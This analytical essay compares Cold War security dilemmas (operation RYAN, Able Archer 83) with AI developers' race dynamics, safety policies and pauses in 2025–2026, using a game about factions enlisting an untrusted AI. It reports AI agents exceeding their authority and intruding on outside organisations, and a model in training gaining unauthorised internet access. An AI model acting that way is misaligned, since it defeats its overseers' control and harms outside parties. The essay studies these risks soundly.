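Neither model fits the race against Germany well. The Allies acted from fear, as in the spiral model, but they were right about Hitler's intentions, though they overestimated his atomic programme. Reassuring him would not have made him less dangerous, and Germany was hardly racing to build a bomb. The spiral model does describe what followed between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, when precautions taken against Germany came to threaten the Soviets, who had been wartime partners.

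Enlisting an untrusted AI resembles building the bomb more than using gas, because it may seem to promise victory and a rival might discover it too late to respond. Those who call for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI usually think of the bomb's success and rarely mention that its builders were racing a programme that did not exist. Two factions might still copy Roosevelt's policy on gas, each promising not to enlist the AI first but to enlist it at once if the other did. But neither could expect evidence of a breach as clear as the piece of bomb casing that Alexander had at Bari.

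## A warning system that fed the fear: the Soviet operation RYAN, 1981–1984

Governments in the Second World War misjudged their enemies' laboratories partly because they made so little effort to watch them, but in the early 1980s the Soviet Union made an enormous effort to watch NATO. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, ordered officers across the West to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. NATO was not preparing one, but officers ordered to find warning signs will usually find some, and their superiors in Moscow could take the reports as proof that the order had been necessary.

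The name RYAN comes from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Much of what outsiders know about the operation comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released it in 2015, with many passages blacked out.

### Why Moscow feared a surprise attack

Most Soviet leaders in 1981 remembered Hitler's surprise attack of June 1941. *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study by the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, traces RYAN partly to that memory. Soviet nuclear forces were also easier to destroy than their size suggested. The Soviets kept no long-range bombers ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18 per cent of their missile submarines were usually at sea. The United States planned to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, which the Soviets calculated would cut Moscow's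 warning of an attack to about eight minutes. The missile could not reach Moscow from there, but sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, overstated its range by 700 kilometres.

The Soviet military's own practices added to the fear. Its doctrine held that whoever launched massed nuclear strikes first would gain an overwhelming advantage, and its troops had used an exercise as cover for entering Czechoslovakia in 1968, so its planners could easily suspect NATO of thinking the same way. To them, moving first looked better than waiting, and an exercise looked like an attack. Jervis thought the security dilemma was most dangerous under these two conditions.

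Yuri Andropov headed the KGB in 1981 and led the Soviet Union from November 1982 until he died in February 1984. In the spring of 1981 he told a KGB conference that Ronald Reagan's new administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first, and this was the version that officers in the field heard. In private he seems to have been calmer. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Simon Miles, 2020), which draws on East European archives, quotes his remarks to the East German security minister that July. Andropov said the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and hoped to gain enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. He may have exaggerated at the conference to make his officers work harder, or he may have thought the danger would come later, once the Americans were far enough ahead.

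### Orders that produced their own evidence

In mid-1981 the KGB told its stations worldwide to report on possible American preparations for a first strike. In February 1983 it sent the stations in NATO countries a "permanent operational assignment" to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack. The assignment estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the attack. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing, which the KGB had never demanded before.

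The instructions covered obvious military matters, such as NATO's war plans and the movements of Reagan's airborne command post, but also flows of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. Miles describes a fuller list from 1984 instructing officers to watch for unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls together, large blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

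Most of these things happen in peacetime. The Warsaw Pact's intelligence services did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. If each sign had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a given fortnight for an innocent reason, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about 95 per cent of fortnights.

Officers in the field also had reason to report alarms they doubted. None of the political officers working on RYAN in the London station believed that an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports on Western military preparations to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that stations had to pass on alarming information even when their officers doubted it. He also said that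 London's reports reinforced the fears in Moscow that had prompted the order.

The northern coalition in the worked example could fall into the same trap. Suppose its leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance that the south has enlisted the AI, and they demand a report from their agents every fortnight. The agents know what headquarters wants, so they send something alarming 95 per cent of the time if the south has enlisted the AI and 90 per cent of the time if it hasn't. Three alarming reports in a row should raise the leaders' suspicion from 5 per cent to only about 6. But if the leaders think an innocent south would produce an alarming report just 20 per cent of the time, the first report raises their suspicion to 20 per cent, the second to 54 and the third to 85. They would pass their 25 per cent threshold for enlisting the AI within a month, although the south had done nothing, because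 they overrated their agents' candour. An untrusted AI that supplied the reports might also have its own reasons for keeping them alarming.

The KGB also drew in its allies. Andropov travelled to Prague to complain that the Czechoslovak service was not doing enough. The Czechoslovak interior minister then told his own leadership that an American surprise attack would come sooner or later, and Prague made looking for signs of one a top priority. A second intelligence service now seemed to back an alarm that a few men in Moscow had started.

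### The computer that compared the two sides

According to the advisory board, the KGB also built a computer model in the 1970s to measure the balance of power, and began using it in 1979. KGB officials had told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, that they could no longer judge the balance reliably without one. The model weighed 40,000 items of data, based on the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret data on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

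The model gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's reading by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The KGB sent the results to the Politburo once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and military leaders were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A redacted source in the declassified report claims that the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the scores, and could not tell how much they influenced its decisions. But it thought that a seemingly scientific number would have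 appealed to Soviet leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers.

The analysts who ran the model assumed that the Americans might attack if they gained decisive superiority. The board never learned what the individual items were, so some may have reflected American intentions, but the danger line depended on relative strength. The American value was always 100, so a bad year for the Soviet economy could bring the score closer to 40 even if Washington did nothing. Any American weapon would also lower the score, even a defensive one, so the model built the security dilemma into its measure of American hostility.

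Miles doubts that anyone with power relied on RYAN's computers. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, told the East Germans that the central decisions about the project had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, his East German counterpart, thought RYAN a burdensome waste of time. One senior party official in Moscow pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles. This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been sending the Politburo scores since 1979. The two accounts may partly describe different things, an existing model of relative strength and a later system for processing warning signs, but outsiders can't check because the KGB's archives are closed.

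RYAN could have fed Soviet fears even though its computers were unfinished. Stations were already sending their fortnightly reports in 1983, and people in Moscow could read them without a computer. But Miles's evidence counts against the idea that a machine nearly triggered a war.

### Able Archer

Every autumn NATO held a headquarters exercise called Able Archer to practise its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, at a tense time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard on 1 September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and the Pershing IIs were due within weeks. In the exercise's fictional war, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe, and finally with an all-out nuclear attack.

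*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists features of the NATO exercises that might have looked like real preparations for war. In the larger series of exercises leading up to Able Archer, the Americans flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence. During Able Archer, staff moved between war headquarters and tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

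The Soviet response was much stronger than in earlier years. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, while the air forces suspended nearly all other flights. Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the heightened alert but knew nothing about RYAN. He recommended against raising the American alert level in response. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", since a matching American alert could have confirmed Soviet fears.

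### How close it came

The board concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike. It thought Soviet commanders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to judge. Jones and colleagues go further and call the war scare real, pointing out that the board had access to American intelligence files that no historian has seen in full.

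Miles replies that American files can show only what Americans thought the Soviets believed. Many accounts of the scare rest on Gordievsky's recollection of an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November, but nobody has found the telegram in any archive. East German and Czechoslovak documents show much less alarm. The East German military knew Able Archer's script beforehand and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise is barely more than a page long. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and discussed mainly domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise had never come to his attention.

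Miles also argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise reached its nuclear phase, which would have been a strange time for anyone expecting an attack to relax. Jones and colleagues, however, cite the board's dates of 4 to 10 November for the suspension of flights. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) corrects an earlier claim that the exercise began on 2 November. If it began on the 7th, the suspension started three days earlier and overlapped with the holiday for the Bolshevik Revolution. Soviet missile crews later said their officers had told them the holiday was the reason for raising their alert.

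Six weeks earlier, on 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system had reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, dismissed the alarm as false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Miles reasons that commanders who lived in daily fear of attack would have questioned that judgement.

Miles's argument about November 1983 is the stronger one. Nobody has produced evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first. But most of his documents come from allies who had better sources than the KGB's stations did, and former Soviet officials had reason to deny that they had panicked. The movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter also suggests that some commanders took the risk of an attack seriously. Nearly all the evidence on both sides is consistent with a Soviet belief that the Americans might attack in some future crisis.

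The East Germans were most reassured by Rainer Rupp, their spy inside NATO headquarters in Brussels, who reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet officers also monitored NATO's nuclear release communications and believed they would recognise a real order. Both sources gave direct evidence about the decision to attack, whereas most of RYAN's signs were only distantly related to it and had many innocent explanations. A faction that suspects its rival of enlisting an AI would likewise learn more from one well-placed witness than from hundreds of ambiguous signs.

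The Americans may also have helped. Miles writes that Reagan, his vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of the exercise on the advice of the National Security Council, so that Moscow would recognise it as a rehearsal. He relies on an October 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. But the advisory board reported that McFarlane did not remember hearing about Able Archer while he was in office, so his account is weak support for the idea that the White House set out to reassure Moscow.

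### What eased the fear

On 18 November 1983, a week after the Able Archer exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should assure them it had no such plans, without going easy on them. The exercise probably did not prompt this. None of the president's daily intelligence briefings mentioned the exercise or the Soviet response while it was under way, and officials in Washington did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after it ended.

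Gordievsky's warnings had little effect in Washington that winter. The British had passed on some of what he told them, and in March 1984 they raised the war scare directly with the Americans. When the British ambassador went to the State Department, its intelligence staff gave the official he was meeting a sceptical briefing meant to "discourage the British". Some American officials suspected that London was using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the Pershings. According to Fischer, Margaret Thatcher did use the Soviet alert to try to change Reagan's view of the Soviet Union, but Reagan had already begun to change it.

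In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan said that the two countries shared an interest in avoiding war and called for dialogue. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and discovering how much they had in common. He offered no concession on missiles, whereas in Osgood's procedure one side makes a small concession that the other can check.

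Moscow did not relax at once. Andropov died in February, and when Reagan sent an emissary with a message for his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, the Kremlin would not receive him. Soviet forces held unusually large exercises that spring. In June, CIA director William Casey sent Reagan a list of warning signs, including the end of military help with the harvest and the conversion of tractor factories to tank production. Reagan called the events "really scary".

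The board dates the return of calm to the autumn of 1984. That September Reagan received Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, at the White House. In January 1985 Gromyko met George Shultz, the American secretary of state, in Geneva, and that November Reagan met Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader. American analysts had dismissed the war scare throughout 1984. Gordievsky's evidence persuaded them only after he escaped to Britain in July 1985, and a 1988 estimate accepted that RYAN had been real.

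Reagan's recognition that the Soviets were afraid probably mattered most, because it made him willing to talk before Moscow was ready. The speech alone cannot explain the calm, since alarming signs continued for months afterwards, and a new generation of Soviet leaders made further progress easier. Perroots's restraint may have prevented a dangerous week, but its importance depends on how frightened the Soviets were. The KGB kept RYAN running until late 1991, years after the fear had faded and a month before the Soviet Union collapsed. Miles writes that the operation had achieved nothing.

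### How a believer in deterrence would read it

A believer in the deterrence model would say that there was little fear to ease. In this view, Moscow talked of war to frighten Western voters into stopping the Pershing deployments, and NATO was right to go ahead because a delay in 1983 would have shown Moscow that threats worked. The Soviets walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, when the first missiles arrived, but they came back to negotiate in 1985 even though the deployment had not stopped. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to scrap the whole class of missiles on both sides.

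According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts judged in December 1983 that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon. Fischer also notes that the Kremlin used the scare for political purposes at home.

The Soviets would have gained little by staging fear in secret orders that they expected no Westerner to read, and in 1985 American analysts strongly doubted that Moscow had meant such documents to leak. Casey's memorandum made a similar point about the military measures. Longer service and fewer consumer goods were burdens on the Soviet Union, which gave its expressions of fear "a dimension of genuineness". Such burdens show that a government is serious but not why, because a country preparing to attack would bear them too.

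The board's main complaint was that analysts had chosen one interpretation and explained away the rest. It wanted them to estimate both the probability of each interpretation and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Wrongly believing the fear was real would hardly raise the risk of war, but wrongly dismissing it could lead to a provocative exercise that triggered a disaster. This argument is persuasive about exercises, where restraint sacrifices little, but weaker about the Pershings, because taking a false fear seriously might have given Moscow what it wanted.

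The approach Reagan described in his diary avoids much of the problem, since he wanted to reassure the Soviets without conceding anything. Glaser recommends something close to this for a rival that may be both greedy and insecure. The Soviet Union could well have been both, since it was fighting in Afghanistan while searching Western car parks for signs of attack.

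## AI companies whose restraint depends on their rivals, 2025–2026

Two leading AI companies have published the circumstances in which a rival's conduct could lead them to take less care with systems they consider dangerous. The KGB, by contrast, kept its list of warning signs secret, so NATO could not know which of its own habits looked like preparations for war.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

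OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revised its rules for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. When OpenAI announced the revision, it reserved the right to loosen its rules, saying it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

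OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

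The argument depends mostly on the third condition. If a rival has already released a system that will help anyone who asks to make a dangerous virus, would-be attackers can use that one, so OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same request, and it loses customers. The northern coalition might reason the same way once it believes that the south has given the AI all it needs. This reasoning is fair when the second system can do only the harm that the first can already do. It is much weaker when the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, because each additional system of that kind adds its own danger.

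Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. One objection is that the least careful developer sets the standard. Suppose four companies all have such a clause and their safeguards could be scored out of ten. Three score 8, and the fourth releases a system that scores 3. The other three may then drop to 4. The clause's fourth condition prevents them from going lower, but one company's release has still allowed three others to halve their safeguards.

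The clause has the advantage that a rumour can't trigger it, because OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released something. Roosevelt's policy on poison gas was similar in this respect. But Roosevelt threatened to retaliate against whoever used gas first, while OpenAI threatens only to relax its own safeguards, which can hardly deter a careless rival.

### Pausing only from in front

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that promise. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. The policy has an appendix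 called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4 that July.

GovAI describes Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards and the others did not, it would fall behind, and less responsible developers might take the lead. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member did not want the company to be bound in advance. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

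A state in the Trust world described by Roussel and colleagues reasons this way. It would wait if it were sure that its rival would too. But any developer can use this argument if it considers itself more careful than the others, as most probably do. The leaders Butterfield described had the same blind spot about their own good intentions.

The condition about a lead is also hard to meet. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If all of them adopted Anthropic's rule, at most one would have to stop, and in a close race none would. OpenAI at least needs evidence of what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic only needs to judge that it is not far enough ahead.

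A company may still do better to keep a weak promise than to make a strong one it would break under pressure. Some evidence suggests that the weaker promise has substance. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation comes from a hostile blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In June the same blogger had mocked Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

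### Claude's share of the work

These companies sell AI systems, but they also use them to build the next ones, and this use comes closest to enlistment. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Work counts as led by Claude if it reaches the level of automation Anthropic labels AL4, where Claude takes the lead and people supervise, so the figure is not the share of research that Claude does alone. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have to trust Claude to some extent to learn how much Anthropic relies on it.

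*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article from Freedom Bunker, says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

The companies have good reason to doubt these systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each made between July and September 2026 of AI agents exceeding their authority and intruding on outside organisations. Amodei considers it dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. Yet Anthropic has Claude help write software to replace outside products that might be insecure, as part of its effort to protect its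 models from theft. This is probably sensible, since AI finds security holes quickly, but if Claude were disloyal, it would be helping to build Anthropic's defences.

While competing with one another, the companies have given access, resources and a little authority to AI systems they cannot vouch for. It is less clear that suspicion of rivals caused this. A company would want a fast and cheap programmer even if it had no competitors, so it would use AI for ordinary work whatever its rivals did. Suspicion probably has more effect on how soon a company puts a new model to work on its successor, and on how long people study the model first.

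*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) cites reporting that some Anthropic employees have come to believe that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Others fiercely dispute this, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

The coalition game shows why such a belief would matter. If the northern leaders valued an AI takeover at 0.2 instead of 0, being the only side to enlist the AI would be worth 0.55 to them, more than the 0.50 they get when neither side enlists it. They would then enlist it whatever the south did, so fairly mild optimism about being ruled by an AI is enough to remove the suspicion threshold.

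### Who slowed down in 2026

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work several times.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger security and controls after the July incident |
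| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training tasks for several weeks | Better alignment and security |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training had gained unauthorised internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' worries about unauthorised behaviour |
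| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, from November to January | Security and alignment, with no incident behind the decision |

On 19 August, before most of these events, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies already seemed "sort of paused". He compared the moment to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, though he noted that the companies had no formal agreement.

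The dates and stated reasons suggest that each company slowed because of trouble with its own systems, and would have had cause to do so even if it had been alone in the market. The only exception was Anthropic's delay in November, which followed no incident, by Amodei's account. This pattern offers little evidence of the reciprocity described by the spiral model, in which one company eases off and its rivals relax in turn.

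Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week OpenAI was dealing with its model's escape onto the internet. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's releases could reflect an attempt to take advantage of the others' caution, as a believer in the deterrence model would say, but they fit equally well with a schedule set months earlier.

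Releases are a poor test of whether a company has paused. A company finishes most of a model's training well before the public sees it, so a pause in September would show up as a missing product the following year. Google's competitors could not tell whether it had slowed down because they did not know how it used its computers that autumn. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI also said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Like the northern coalition, which cannot see whether the south has abstained, the companies cannot see whether their rivals are holding back.

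Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer pauses were a good first step, but that the companies still lacked serious preventative controls. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictability matters to the spiral because a company that stops only after an accident gives its rivals little idea of what it will do when nothing has gone wrong.

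### A letter, an essay and a matching pledge

Employees of the leading laboratories acted before their chief executives did. That summer they circulated a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they complained that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace", according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The signatories wanted governments to support an international effort to develop such tools. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its staff had signed the letter.

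The letter was weak evidence that any company would slow down, because its signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible but did not promise one. A company that meant to race could have let its employees sign without changing its plans. The letter did show people in each laboratory that many of their counterparts elsewhere shared their worries, which matters if each company races partly because it believes the others are full of enthusiasts.

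Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, gave up much more when he resigned in September, before his equity had vested, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His sacrifice showed that he was sincere, but not how either company would behave.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the July incident at OpenAI might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the dangers of that period's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considered current models good enough to learn from, and believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work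 could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its practices and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step only, which is roughly how Osgood's procedure begins. No company could take the second step alone, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that Amodei wanted governments to grant limited exemptions from competition law so that companies could discuss it.

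The evaluators are the best of these signals because they burden a cheating company much more than an honest one. Hosting them takes some privacy and staff time, but a company that secretly breaks its promises also risks exposure, since the evaluators work in its offices. Inspection kept the ambitious south to its word in the same way.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied almost immediately that he agreed, and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The promise would require little of him until evaluators arrived. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing.

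Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His disagreement may be more informative than Musk's support, because a company planning to exploit its rivals' restraint has reason to applaud it, like the determined builders in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Zuckerberg did not falsely reassure the other companies, but he also gave them no way to check Meta's delay and no reason to expect another.

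### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic carried out its pledge on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company may remove certain material, including customer data and some details of model design. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The same article described OpenAI's matching scheme as still only a promise.

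Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access is valuable. Outside testers used to see a model just before its release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator itself.

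Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The blogger thezvi praised both companies' commitments in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but concluded that neither commitment had "entirely survived contact with reality", because laboratories have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying.

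The idea did spread, in a diluted form. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei thinks good practice spreads partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Thezvi objects that a company running this race pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards, which he thinks are still woefully inadequate.

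That second essay appeared on 30 November. In it, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. He would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable, though safety research was exempt.

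If the leading American companies are about three months apart, six weeks is nearly half the gap, so Amodei had some reason to call the delay "very substantial". But smaller-scale research continued, which will recover part of the lost time, and Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language explainer, quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slower pace suits the laboratories because each new model costs much more than the last. If he is right, a company with no interest in safety might want the same delay, so rivals should treat it as weaker evidence of concern for safety.

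Tech Trenches raises the more basic question of how anyone outside Anthropic could know that a delay had happened, when nobody outside had seen the original date. The post's partial answer is that Anthropic had warned investors, in a document filed with regulators on 26 October before its shares went on sale, that it had recently delayed pre-training a new model "for more than a month". Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such a document, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The warning therefore gives a suspicious competitor better evidence than the chief executive's essay does. METR's staff may be able to check such dates in future, which is one of the things Amodei intended evaluators to do.

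OpenAI answered within hours, but it did not copy the delay or the 14-day wait. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each threshold. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes them as wanting shared standards to avoid putting "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". The same concern lay behind the April 2025 clause, in which OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards towards a careless rival's level, but this time it asked for a rule that would raise the rival's safeguards.

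OpenAI offered one concession that others can use. It will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. A company planning to race ahead in secret would not want to do this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so the figures are an imperfect signal. Publishing them could also backfire, because a rival that learns it is further behind than it thought may speed up.

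When each company's policy depends on what its rivals do, the obvious solution is an agreement between them. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals who agree to produce less may be forming a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei instead proposes a law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. A regulator could extend the wait. If the regulator could catch violators, a company would no longer have to guess whether its American rivals were waiting.

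David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of scaring the public into rules that would shield it from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, but would let the regulator decide where to draw that line.

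## The United States and China: each suspected of racing, 2024–2026

American companies can ask Congress for a rule that would bind their domestic rivals, but no authority stands above the United States and China. Herz thought this condition produced security dilemmas. Each government has to find out whether the other is racing, which means trying to build more powerful AI before its rival does, and whether it has enlisted an AI it can't vouch for. A government could do one without the other. For example, it could build a powerful system and keep it locked in a laboratory, or it could open its networks to a mediocre one it had bought. Most of the public argument has been about racing.

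### What Washington means by winning

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people). The Trump administration then made the race its official theme. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects some of its statements. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Vice President JD Vance worried that Americans who paused for safety might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In September 2026, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

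American officials have meant different things by winning the AI race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration came to believe that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance, and it tried to slow China by cutting off its supply of advanced chips. Trump's advisers were less interested in AGI. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. On that view, selling chips to China could be a way to win. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to ship its H200 model there under certain conditions.

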